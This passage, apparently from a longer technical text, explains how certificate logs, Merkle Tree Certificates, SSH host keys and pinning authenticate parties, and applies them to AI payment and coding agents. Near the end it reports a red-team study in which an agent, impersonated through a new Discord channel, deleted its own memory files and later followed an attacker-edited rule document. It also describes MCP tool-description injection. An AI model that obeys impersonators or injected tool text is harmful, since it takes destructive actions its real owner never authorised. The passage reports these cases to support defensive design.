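        /     \              /     \
      H12     H34          H56     H78
      / \     / \          / \     / \
    H1   H2 H3   H4      H5   H6 H7   H8
```

The operator signs the root, which depends on every certificate in the log. To prove that Brightwell's certificate is included, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. Anyone who has the certificate can then do the rest:

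1. Hash the certificate to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

If the certificate were not in the tree, the operator would have to invent hashes that produced the same root, which is not feasible.

A consistency proof shows that nothing has disappeared since an earlier date. Suppose someone noted the root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78. Hashing the first two together must give the old root. Hashing H56 with H78 gives H5678, and hashing H1234 with that must give the new root. If both checks succeed, both roots were computed from the same H1234 and H56, so the log still has the first six certificates, unaltered and in the same order. If the operator had removed the second certificate, H1234 would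 be different, and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

An inclusion proof for a log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. Consistency proofs grow at about the same rate.

| Certificates in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 |

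A single error can force a log to stop accepting certificates. In 2021 a flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, gave one entry in a DigiCert log the wrong hash. The tree no longer matched its signed root, so DigiCert had to stop adding certificates to that log.

### Signed timestamps and what browsers demand

Browsers do not normally receive any of these proofs. Before a CA issues a certificate, it sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it. A browser has the public keys of the logs its maker accepts and uses them to check the signatures on the timestamps without contacting a log.

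Chrome has required timestamps for all certificates issued after April 30, 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox did not require them on desktop computers until 2025. Chrome requires two timestamps for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for those that last longer, and the timestamps must come from at least two operators.

Other software is much less strict. Cloudflare notes that most DNS clients accept certificates without any evidence of logging. The usual programming libraries do too. An agent that connects through such a library gets little from CT, because an attacker can leave the false certificate out of the logs. Requiring timestamps would be a fairly small change to the library, and the rest of CT can't protect the agent without that change.

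### A log with two versions

A timestamp is the log operator's promise to add a certificate to the log, so somebody has to check that the operator kept it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, lets anyone who has seen a timestamp request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't produce that proof, the failure is evidence against the log. The check happens afterwards so that users don't have to wait for it.

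A dishonest operator could get around this check by keeping two trees. It shows the victim's browser a tree with the false certificate and shows Brightwell a tree without it. Each tree has a valid root, valid inclusion proofs and a consistent history, so neither side can detect the fraud unless they compare roots.

Researchers proposed that browsers and monitors exchange roots, which they called gossip, but the practice never became common. One difficulty is that a browser asking about a particular certificate reveals which site its user has visited. Browser makers rely mostly on the rule about separate operators, under which at least two would have to cheat together. Chrome also checks a small sample of the timestamps its users encounter. These measures make a split view risky for a log that serves millions of people, though the risk is perhaps smaller for a log that shows a false view to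 a single target.

### What people have found in the logs

The logs have exposed bad certificates that audits missed, including those that led to Symantec's removal. In 2016 Facebook reported that its monitoring had flagged two Let's Encrypt certificates for subdomains of fb.com. A hosting company had ordered them with approval from one Facebook team, but the security team didn't know. Facebook had them revoked within hours. The certificates were harmless, but Facebook would have responded the same way to a real attack.

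Certificate logs help expose interception only if someone checks them, as the case of the Russian messaging service jabber.ru shows. In October 2023 its operators discovered that someone had been using certificates from Let's Encrypt to intercept encrypted connections to their servers at two hosting companies. They noticed only because the interceptor had let one certificate expire, which gave users an error. When they searched the logs, which had been public throughout, they found certificates going back to April that they hadn't ordered. The interception may have lasted six months.

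A domain owner can read the logs directly or pay a monitoring service to do it. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tested both options. The smallest set of logs that an owner needed to follow grew by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day, which is too much for most companies. The study also compared five monitoring services on about three million certificates belonging to 6,000 popular websites. None of the services could guarantee a complete list for a domain, so an empty result did not prove that the logs held no certificates for it. For some domains, even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. These figures are seven years old, and the services have changed since.

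A monitor also detects only the problems it checks for. In October 2026 the security researcher Scott Helme publicised a flaw in eight intermediate certificates of eMudhra, an Indian CA. Their private keys, which should have been random numbers of about 116 digits, were numbers between 4 and 237. Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, quotes an engineer who found it "bonkers that no one noticed."

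Anyone could have noticed that the keys were guessable, since a certificate contains the public key and a program that tries the first few hundred private keys would find a match almost at once. People who watch the logs mostly look for unexpected names, so a correct name on a guessable key goes unnoticed. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked the eight certificates and that eMudhra gave up its certificate business. Before the certificates were blocked, anyone who guessed a key could have signed a certificate for any website, although a browser that enforced logging would still have required timestamps from the logs.

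### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up names. Many of them connect over an encrypted channel and rely on a certificate for that address. Someone who had a false certificate and could intercept the traffic could give those devices a wrong address for any site.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve such certificates without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said that it had been testing its systems and that staff had entered the wrong address. It revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, so someone there seems to have noticed the mistake repeatedly without preventing it from happening again. The certificates also listed unregistered domains and named a fictional organisation, "TEST D.D."

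All twelve certificates were in public logs. The first had been there for more than 18 months when a post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to the problem on September 1, 2025. Three of the certificates were still usable then, and the oldest of those three had been issued in May.

Cloudflare was slow to react even after that. Two people reported the certificates through its programme for reporting security flaws, on September 2 and early on September 3, and staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team about 30 hours after the first report. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina had revoked the last of them by the next morning.

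Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to catch this, because it operates CT logs and sells alerts about suspicious certificates to its customers. It gives three reasons for missing these certificates. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numeric addresses. It owned too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

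Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said that the private keys had never left its control, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not trust Fina. Most DNS clients did not require Fina to log its certificates, so Cloudflare called the discovery lucky.

Logging therefore protects a name only if someone watches the logs for that name, can tell a false certificate from a genuine one and has a way to get the false one blocked. The number of genuine entries to sort through is the problem most likely to get worse. A company with 1,000 names that replaces each certificate every 30 days creates about 12,000 log entries a year. If it replaces them every four days, it creates about 91,000. People can't read that many, but software can compare each logged certificate with a list of the keys the company generated and report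 only the certificates whose keys aren't on the list.

### Static logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

Running a log in the original design is expensive because a server has to compute proofs on request from a very large database. In 2024, Let's Encrypt and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda introduced a cheaper design called Sunlight. The operator publishes the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, which hold up to 256 hashes each, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. Full tiles never change, so they are easy to copy and cache. The log also adds a certificate to the tree before returning a timestamp, so nobody has to trust a promise to add it within 24 hours.

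Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) make the log part of the certificate. They were designed because signatures that could resist a quantum computer are large. Today's common elliptic-curve signatures take about 64 bytes. *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構*, an iThome news report from Taiwan on Let's Encrypt's plans, gives 2,420 bytes for a signature under the new standard ML-DSA-44 and 1,312 for a public key. A CA's signature and two timestamps would take 7,260 bytes. With the other keys and signatures, one connection could need more than 10 kilobytes before any of the page arrived, which would slow connections and cause some to fail.

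With MTCs, a CA keeps its own public log of everything it issues and signs the root of the tree, which can cover millions of certificates at once. A website's certificate then consists mainly of an inclusion proof. There are two kinds:

- A standalone certificate is ready immediately. It carries the proof and signatures on the root from the CA and from at least one other party, a mirror, which keeps a copy of the log and checks it.
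- A landmark-relative certificate follows, typically a couple of hours later. By then browsers have received certain roots, called landmarks, through their regular updates, so the certificate needs the proof but no signatures on the root.

In Let's Encrypt's comparison, the proof takes 736 bytes, enough for 23 hashes and a tree of about 8.4 million certificates. The server still sends its public key and a signature for the connection, for a total of about 4,500 bytes. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) points out that a stronger signature algorithm on the root would not make the proof larger.

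Google's statement that a CA can't issue an MTC without putting it in a public tree is true only if the browser requires a mirror. Otherwise a dishonest CA could create a split view by signing a second, private tree and showing it to its victims. Chrome requires a standalone certificate to have two signatures, one of them from a mirror that Chrome recognises, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026). Chrome's servers will also check that mirrors have a copy of the log before they accept a landmark. Apple will require three signatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). These rules address split views much more directly than today's logs do, because a second party must sign the same tree before anyone accepts the certificate.

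The test rules require logs to keep an entry for only 14 days after the certificate expires, which could weaken later investigations. For a seven-day certificate, this guarantees a public record for only three weeks. Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1 had expired more than six months before anyone reported it, so under that minimum its entry could already have been deleted. Monitors can keep their own copies for longer, and it would be wise for some to do so.

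Google is also exploring whether CAs could publish the evidence from their domain checks. Outsiders could then test whether a CA had good reason to accept an applicant's claim to a domain. Today's logs show only that the CA accepted it.

### The move to MTCs in 2026

MTCs are still being tested, and the schedule keeps getting shorter. Google's February 2026 plan began with a joint experiment with Cloudflare, in which a conventional certificate backed up every MTC. Selected log operators were to start issuing MTCs in early 2027, and other CAs could join from the third quarter. In September, *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced that Cloudflare was building a CA to issue MTCs. Let's Encrypt (2026) has more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency for the same work.

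On December 2, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography now in use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the algorithms the agency wanted people to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. No official has confirmed this inference.

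Browser makers and CAs are acting before confirmation. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on December 3 a plan for Chrome to stop trusting CA keys on P-256, the most common of these curves, on March 15, 2027. The same day, Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) gave a non-binding target of early February 2027 for making MTCs generally available.

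This threat also affects CT, because logs usually sign their timestamps with P-256 keys. If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough resources could forge timestamps as well as certificates, and a browser would accept a secret certificate as logged. MTCs won't remove the threat as long as browsers still accept the old kind of certificate. Google plans to let websites opt out of the old kind, but only in the third phase of its rollout.

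### What logging would do for a paying agent

Suppose a thief tricks a CA into signing a certificate for Brightwell's domain, diverts the payment agent's connection and supplies a different account number. The certificate has valid timestamps. Brightwell's monitor may report it within a day, and Brightwell can then have it revoked. By then the $50,000 will be gone, because a bank transfer can take seconds and the thief will move the money on at once.

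The same log entry may still protect the next customer. It also gives investigators a date, the name of the CA and the key the thief used. Browsers may stop trusting a CA that repeatedly issues false certificates, so CT discourages CAs from being careless and makes long campaigns like the one in Iran harder to sustain. It does little to deter a thief who needs the certificate for only one payment.

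CT does not help against a look-alike domain if Brightwell watches only for its own name. The thief's certificate for brightwell-billing.test is correctly issued and logged. A monitor would have to search for similar names, which produces many more false alarms.

### Waiting for an entry to age

An agent could turn discovery after the fact into discovery before the act by waiting. It would note the certificate and the payment details when the invoice arrives, hold the payment for some days and then check again. The average saving from the wait is

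p × d × L

where p is the chance that the details are false, d the chance that someone discovers this and makes it known during the wait, and L the loss. If one $50,000 payment in 1,000 has false details and watchers catch half of those in time, the wait saves $25 per payment on average. If nobody is watching, d is zero and so is the saving. A week's wait would have achieved nothing against most of the Fina certificates or in the jabber.ru case.

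The second check matters as much as the wait, because if Brightwell has had the false certificate revoked but the agent's library ignores revocation, the agent will still pay the thief a week later.

The delay may not matter for invoices, which are often due in 30 days. Installing software is more urgent, but programmers have begun to accept a delay there too. In September 2025 attackers took over a developer's npm account and published malicious versions of widely used packages. Those versions were removed within hours. That month the package manager pnpm added a setting that lets users choose a minimum age for the versions it installs. A one-day minimum would have blocked the malicious versions.

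An agent should not rely on the age of a site's current certificate. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects Apple's policy to limit Merkle Tree Certificates to seven days and describes websites replacing them after four. An agent that required a certificate to be at least a week old would refuse every site that followed this schedule. It could instead check how long the same key has been in the logs for that domain, but many sites generate a new key at each renewal.

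The date a domain first appeared in the logs is more useful. If Brightwell has supplied the company for three years but the domain on its latest invoice got its first certificate on Tuesday, the agent should stop. A patient thief can defeat this rule by registering the domain months early, but it would still catch the many who set up a domain and use it in the same week.

### Asking a monitor before acting

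The agent could also look up the domain's certificate history with a monitoring service just before it pays. If Brightwell has used one CA for years, but an hour ago a different CA issued the certificate the agent is checking, the agent has a reason to ask a person.

The Fina case shows a weakness in this method. Cloudflare's genuine certificate for 1.1.1.1 came from DigiCert, so the first one from Fina would have looked odd. But nobody objected to it, and by August 2025 the logs held eleven earlier certificates from Fina for the same address. Software that learned what was normal from the logs would probably have accepted the twelfth. The method would also raise false alarms. When browsers dropped Entrust, its customers had to move to other CAs at about the same time, and each move would have looked suspicious.

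A lookup also reveals to the monitoring service whom the company is about to pay. The service may be slow, incomplete or offline, so the agent's software needs a fixed rule for those cases. If the software proceeds whenever the monitor fails to answer, an attacker can get past the check by blocking the query, as with revocation checks. For a large payment, the software should hold the money and alert a person.

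The monitor has only a list of the certificates CAs issued, so Brightwell has to compare it with what it ordered. A company can also ask its suppliers to check changes to their bank details, which no CT log contains. When anyone changes the account number in Brightwell's supplier record, the company's software could notify Brightwell using the contact details on file before the change, and hold payments to the new account for several days. This is weaker than a phone call, because silence might mean only that nobody at Brightwell read the notice. But it costs almost nothing, so a company could do it for every change, even those too small to justify a call.

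## Trust on first use in SSH and key pinning

An agent that uses certificate authorities, logs and monitors depends on the care of these third parties. A relying party can do without them if it has dealt with the other party before and still has that party's key. It then checks continuity, meaning whether this is the same party as last time. This check does not establish who the party is. If a thief answered the payment agent's first enquiry to Brightwell and the agent stored the thief's key, the thief will pass every later check.

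Trust on first use (TOFU) means accepting a key at first contact, remembering it and giving a warning if it later changes. It is the usual method in SSH (Secure Shell), the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote servers and programmers use to send code to sites such as GitHub. runZero's *How to detect SSH key reuse* explains that TOFU can't confirm a server's identity, only that it hasn't changed. This limited check protects much of the internet. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of nearly 21 million SSH services in May 2022.

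### What an SSH client does with a host key

An SSH server has one or more key pairs, called host keys, which its software normally generates during installation. Suppose an administrator connects to Brightwell's server, files.brightwell.test, for the first time:

1. The server sends its public host key and a signature over the exchange so far, which the client tests.
2. The client looks up files.brightwell.test in a list of known hosts on the administrator's computer and finds no entry.
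3. It displays a fingerprint of the key and asks whether to continue. The administrator can answer yes or no, or paste in a fingerprint from another source for the client to compare.
4. If the administrator accepts, the client stores the key under the server's name and connects.

On later visits, the client compares the server's key with the stored one. If they match, it connects without asking. If they differ, it ends the connection and displays a large warning that includes the line "IT IS POSSIBLE THAT SOMEONE IS DOING SOMETHING NASTY!" and gives an eavesdropper and an ordinary key change as possible causes. To connect again, the administrator has to delete or replace the stored key.

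At the first connection, an attacker on the network path can impersonate the server and offer a different key. If the administrator accepts it, the client stores the attacker's key under Brightwell's name. The attacker can then collect the password, use it to log in to the real server, and relay traffic between the client and the server, reading and altering it. The client gives no warning until the attacker leaves and the real server's key fails to match the stored one. The warning therefore comes after the attack and makes the real server look suspect.

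### Why SSH spread without an authority

When Tatu Ylonen designed SSH in 1995, ordinary servers had no key infrastructure to use. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the later standard, allows two ways of linking a server's name to its key. A certificate authority can certify the link, or each client can keep its own list of names and keys. The list can become a burden to maintain, but it needs no central administration or coordination with others. One person could therefore install SSH on a server and a laptop and benefit the same day, without buying a certificate or persuading anyone else to join.

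Ylonen and Lonvick call using SSH without a reliable link between server and key "inherently insecure", and they advise that clients should not normally allow unchecked connections by default. Yet they also suggest, as one possible strategy, accepting the first key unchecked and comparing all later ones with it. They justify this by arguing that "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used."

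The alternatives in use at the time, such as telnet, gave no comparable protection. With SSH, someone who only listens to the network learns nothing useful, even if the user never checks a key, so an attacker has to intervene actively and at the right moment. *Man-in-the-middle attack in SSH*, from SSH Communications Security, the company Ylonen founded, explains that users can accept the first key because an attack on the network is unlikely at any given time. This is a reasonable risk for someone who connects to a new server a few times a year.

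The standard describes unchecked connections as a transitional convenience until a widespread key infrastructure emerged, but none emerged for SSH. Ylonen (2019), in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, concludes that trust on first use was great for grass-roots deployment but offers little security in large organisations, where servers constantly come and go. Some banks have used certificates for their SSH servers successfully, but others found the management tools too expensive.

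### Whether people compare fingerprints

The first connection is safe if the user checks that the server's key fingerprint matches one from a trustworthy source, such as the server's administrator. In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) wanted to find out how easily a similar-looking fingerprint would fool people. An attacker can generate keys until one has a fingerprint that resembles the real one. In Gutmann's example, both fingerprints begin with 86:9c:cc and end with d7, but most of the characters in between differ.

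Before running the experiment, Gutmann asked support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how often anyone had contacted them to verify a changed host key. The staff could not recall or find any case in several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because similar fingerprints could not do worse than completely different ones that nobody checked.

This evidence is weak in one respect, because the support staff would not have known if a user had compared the fingerprint with a web page or asked a colleague. But Ylonen reports the same behaviour from years of work with large companies, and says checking is too cumbersome even for experts to do reliably. The option to paste in a fingerprint removes the tedious comparison, but the user still has to get the right fingerprint from somewhere.

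Gutmann also describes an attack that avoids the changed-key warning. SSH then had two versions, and a server used a different key for each. If a client had stored the key for one version, the attacker's tool offered only the other version. The client had no stored key for that version, so the user got the mild first-contact question instead of the alarming warning. Modern clients have dropped the old version, but the trick works against any system that remembers a party's keys for only some of the ways to reach that party.

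### Host keys that many servers share

A continuity check is useful only if nobody else has the private key. *Journeys in Hosting 1/x* (2025) reports a scan of servers at LightNode, a hosting company. RSA was the most common type of host key, and the 29,776 addresses that presented one shared only 478 different keys. One key appeared at more than 10,000 addresses, all apparently set up from the company's Ubuntu 22.04 template.

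LightNode seems to have put ready-made SSH host keys in its server templates. Anyone who rents an Ubuntu 22.04 server from LightNode can read its private key and use it to impersonate any other customer's server that still has the same key. The attacker would first have to divert a victim's connection, which the article considers fairly unlikely, but the victim's client would then find the expected key and show no warning. Customers can fix this by generating new keys, if they know about the problem.

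LightNode is an extreme case of a common fault, sharing host keys between machines. Ylonen describes a technically skilled organisation that used one host key on 30,000 machines, and cites an earlier internet scan in which 65% of host keys appeared on more than one host. Some sharing is harmless, such as when one machine has several addresses, but keys that outsiders can obtain are more worrying. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) searched container images (ready-made packages of software) for private keys left inside and found 275,269 hosts relying on 740 such keys, counting both SSH host keys and TLS certificates.

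### Publishing fingerprints in the DNS

If a server's owner publishes the host key's fingerprint in a DNS record called SSHFP, users don't have to compare it themselves. The client fetches the record, checks its DNSSEC signature and compares the fingerprint with the server's key. The client then no longer has to trust the key blindly on first contact, much as DANE would allow for websites.

Hardly any domains publish their SSH host key fingerprints in signed DNS records. Neef and Wisiol looked up 136.5 million domain names taken from certificate transparency logs and found SSHFP records, which hold these fingerprints, for 17,672, or about one in 8,000. For 10,378 of these names, at least one published fingerprint matched the server's key, but 6,482 of those lacked DNSSEC, so an attacker could have forged the record along with the key. That leaves 3,896 names with a matching, signed record,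 about one in 35,000. The rate among SSH servers is still tiny, though it must be higher than this because many domains have no SSH server.

*Fix it*, a later study of German domains by Hennig, Neef and Mayer, found records on 0.04% of 26.5 million subdomains. Half of those with a server the researchers could reach had mismatched fingerprints or no DNSSEC. The researchers wrote to 518 domain owners about such faults, and 27% fixed them.

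OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has been able to check these records for about 20 years, but only if the user turns the check on. Publishing them is also awkward because, according to Ylonen, most organisations make DNS changes difficult for server administrators, who would need one each time they reinstalled a server. With the check on, people no longer had to compare keys themselves, but they still had to keep two sets of records in agreement.

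### GitHub's new key, March 2023

In March 2023 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, discovered that its private RSA host key had briefly been visible in a public repository. It replaced the key at about 05:00 UTC on March 24. GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023) attributes the exposure to accidental publication rather than a break-in and reports no sign that anyone misused the key.

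Users whose computers had stored the old key now got the full warning about a possible attack. One of them, the Perl developer Dave Mitchell, asked a mailing list in *github changed ssh key?* (Mitchell, 2023) whether GitHub had really changed its key "or am I seeing a genuine man-in-middle attack, or what?" His SSH client could not distinguish between the two, because it could detect only that the new key differed from the stored one. Some users may have seen the new key before the official switch, since it had appeared briefly from about 02:30 during preparations.

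When GitHub changed its RSA SSH host key, automated systems had nobody to ask whether to trust the new one. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, a mailing-list thread started by Johnson (2023) among users of laboratory control software, one participant reported more than 100 emails about failed jobs. The failures were inconvenient but correct, because the other party's key had changed without explanation.

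Before GitHub replaced its leaked key, a thief who had it could have impersonated the site without triggering any warning, yet GitHub's legitimate new key triggered warnings on clients that had saved the old one. A continuity check treats whoever has the old key as genuine, so it can't detect an impostor who has stolen that key, and it flags the owner's replacement key as a possible attack.

Users had to get the new key from another source. GitHub published it on its website and gave a command that deleted the old entry and downloaded the current keys over HTTPS. Recovery therefore relied on certificate authorities, which SSH was designed to work without. A user who deleted the old key without downloading the new ones was again trusting the first key offered, which could have been anyone's.

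Most key changes are legitimate, which makes a warning about one hard to take seriously. Ylonen estimates that a company with 100,000 servers may reinstall 2,000 of them every day, usually with new keys. That is 730,000 changes a year. If each caused one warning and attackers caused ten more, about one warning in 73,000 would indicate an attack.

A planned key change doesn't have to cause a warning. OpenSSH can accept a server's additional keys over a connection it already trusts, so the server can introduce its next key while the old one still works. This is unsafe after a leak, because the thief could introduce a key too. GitHub had two other host keys, of different types, that had not leaked. Users whose clients relied on those keys noticed nothing, which is a good reason to store more than one key for an important party.

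### Pinning on the web and how sites locked themselves out

Trust on first use records whichever key appears first, whereas pinning fixes the acceptable keys in advance. Pins built into the browser, like those that exposed the DigiNotar certificate, worked for a few large sites, but a browser maker could not maintain pins by hand for the whole web.

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) let any site set its own pins. The site sent browsers a list of key fingerprints with a time limit, and until the limit expired, the browser refused any certificate chain that contained none of the listed keys. A site could pin its own key or a CA's. It also had to list an unused backup key in case it lost the main one. A browser had to get the first list over an unpinned connection, so HPKP was a form of trust on first use.

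Browsers stored a site's pins, so a mistake in managing them could lock out returning visitors. *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* (Biilmann) describes how this made the web design magazine Smashing Magazine unavailable to most of its visitors for several days in October 2016. The site's pins listed three keys and lasted a year. When its certificate was about to expire, staff installed one with a new key and replaced the old key's fingerprint in the list with the new one. Returning visitors' browsers still had the old list, so they refused the new certificate. They could not get the new list because it could arrive only over the connection they were refusing. Staff could not go back to the old certificate either, because it had expired.

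A site could change keys safely by switching to a backup key that browsers had already stored, or by announcing the new key a full year before using it. Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) judged that pinning was too demanding for most site owners, who could lose their business through a serious mistake. In August 2016 only 375 of the million most popular sites used HPKP.

HPKP could also harm sites that had never used it. An attacker who broke into a server could send visitors pins for keys that only the attacker held, wait for browsers to store them, and then demand a ransom for the keys. The owner might regain control of the server within a day and still be unreachable to those visitors for months. This risk was one reason for Chrome's plan to withdraw HPKP, which Palmer (2017) announced in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, though nobody had confirmed a case by then. Another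 reason was that site owners couldn't predict which chain of certificates a visitor's device would build, so even careful pins might fail. Safari and Edge had never supported HPKP. Chrome removed it in January 2019, and Firefox disabled it a year later.

Palmer recommended certificate transparency as the replacement for pinning. One reply correctly objected that transparency, unlike a pin, does not block a false certificate, and nothing has since given ordinary websites that protection. But most of them were far more likely to lock out their own visitors with a pin than to face a false certificate.

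A company that pins its suppliers' keys or account numbers for a payment agent faces much less danger than a site that used HPKP, which stored the site's pins in millions of browsers that the site could not reach. The company keeps its own supplier records, so if Brightwell changes its key without notice, one payment is delayed until somebody phones Brightwell and corrects the entry. The company should decide what goes into those records, because if Brightwell's server could set pins that lasted a year, anyone who controlled the server for an afternoon could do the same.

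### A false owner in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 experiment that showed what happens when a binding is not available where an AI agent needs it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break several agents that had email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner whose orders it was supposed to follow. The owner of one agent, Ash, was Chris.

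A researcher who was not Ash's owner asked Ash for other users' private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord lets people change display names freely, but each account keeps a permanent user ID. Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused again.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not access the earlier conversation from there, including the suspicions it had recorded. It accepted the researcher as its owner, mostly because of the name and the tone of the messages. It then followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

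In the first channel, Ash could compare the sender's ID with what it already knew about Chris, but in the new channel it had nothing to compare the ID with. This was a first contact with "Chris", and a display name is no better evidence of identity than the nickname a stranger suggests in a petname system. As in the attack on SSH's two versions, the attacker avoided a failed comparison by moving to a place where the victim had no stored identifier.

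Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. That would have helped, but Ash could edit its own instructions, and the researcher got it to do so. The ID should be in a file that the agent can read but not change, and ordinary software should compare the sender's ID with it before any privileged command runs. The ID works only on Discord, so if Chris writes by email, the agent needs a separate binding for that address.

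This case involved a single agent, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, in a study meant to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. It shows that an agent can check an identifier correctly in one conversation and skip the check in the next. Newer models may be more cautious.

### A thousand first contacts

Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. If such an agent relies on TOFU, every session is a first use, which makes it much riskier to rely on SSH's assumption that an attack is unlikely at any given time.

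As an illustration, suppose that an attacker is present at one first contact in 1,000, and that whenever this happens the agent accepts the attacker's key. If 1,000 sessions all start without memory, the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once follows from the same formula as for the 100 CAs:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If each first contact has an independent 0.1% chance of being intercepted, an agent that accepts a key afresh in every session has about a 10% chance of being intercepted at least once in 100 sessions, and more than a 99% chance in 5,000. If the agent instead stores the key in its first session and reads it in all later ones, only the first contact is exposed, and the chance stays at 0.1%.

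The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and attacks may cluster, as CA failures can. An attacker who controls the company's network may be present at hundreds of sessions in a row. Memory helps here too if the agent stored the genuine key before the attacker arrived, because the agent would then detect the change in each session.

Memory also makes a careful first check practical. Nobody will phone Brightwell before each of 1,000 sessions, but one call before the first payment takes little effort. Without memory, the agent takes the same risk in every session and can't benefit from an earlier check.

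Everything that acts for the company has to share the same memory. A coding agent that starts each task in a fresh container has an empty list of known hosts, so it treats GitHub as a new host on every task. Its operators can copy GitHub's public host keys into the container in advance. An invoice agent and a payment agent should likewise read the same supplier record. One false entry then misleads every session that reads it, which is another reason to control who can change the record.

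If a key doesn't match, the agent should stop and report it, as with a rejected certificate, and leave the old entry in place. An agent with permission to edit the list could delete the old key, accept the new one and carry on, as many people do.

### Tools that change after approval

A stored identifier can also still match after the content it points to has changed. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added special days with their own rules, along with a list of banned members. Ash followed the new rules, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. Ash could have detected the first edit by comparing the text with a stored hash, but not by checking the link, which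 stayed the same.

Tools create the same problem. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server sends the agent's software a description of each tool, which the model reads to decide when and how to use it. A person may approve a tool after reading its description, but the server can change the description later. Suppose a company approves a tool that looks up invoices. A month later, the server adds an instruction to the description to take account numbers from the supplier's latest email. The tool still has the same name and comes from the same server with a valid certificate, but if that email is forged, the agent may pay the forger.

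Security researchers call this a rug pull, and the usual proposal is to pin the description. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs released a scanner that stores a hash of each tool's description and reports any change. The agent's software can also refuse to use a changed tool until someone approves the new version. The hash should cover everything the model reads, including the names and explanations of the tool's inputs, since an attacker can put instructions there too.

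Pinned tool descriptions will cause false alarms like those GitHub's users saw, because correcting a typo changes the hash, just as adding a malicious instruction does. Showing reviewers which words changed would let them settle most of these alarms quickly, whereas a person can't tell from two SSH fingerprints whether a change is legitimate. If a tool's description changes every week, though, people will probably approve new versions without reading them.

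Pinning a tool's description also doesn't prevent changes to what the tool does. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the server's owner can replace the program without changing the description. A company can avoid this by running a pinned version of the program on its own machines.

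## Who performs the check, people, software or the model

Certificates, host keys, logs and pinned tool descriptions can show that something is wrong, but a person or a system then has to decide what to do about it. On the web, users once made most of these decisions, and browser makers gradually took over many of them. With agents, the model can also read a warning and decide whether to stop.

### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

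A browser that can't validate a certificate may show a warning and let the user continue. Early laboratory studies reviewed in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) suggested that most people do continue. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 participants dismissed a Firefox warning without reading it, and only one participant could later tell the researchers what it was about.

For *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's, and showed them a certificate warning on the way. The table gives the percentage who clicked through the warning.

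| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90 | 95 |
| Firefox 3 | 55 | 60 |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90 | 100 |

Participants were only slightly more careful at the bank, even though they had much more to lose there. The browser they used made a bigger difference. Firefox 2 used a small dialog box, which Firefox 3 replaced with a full page.

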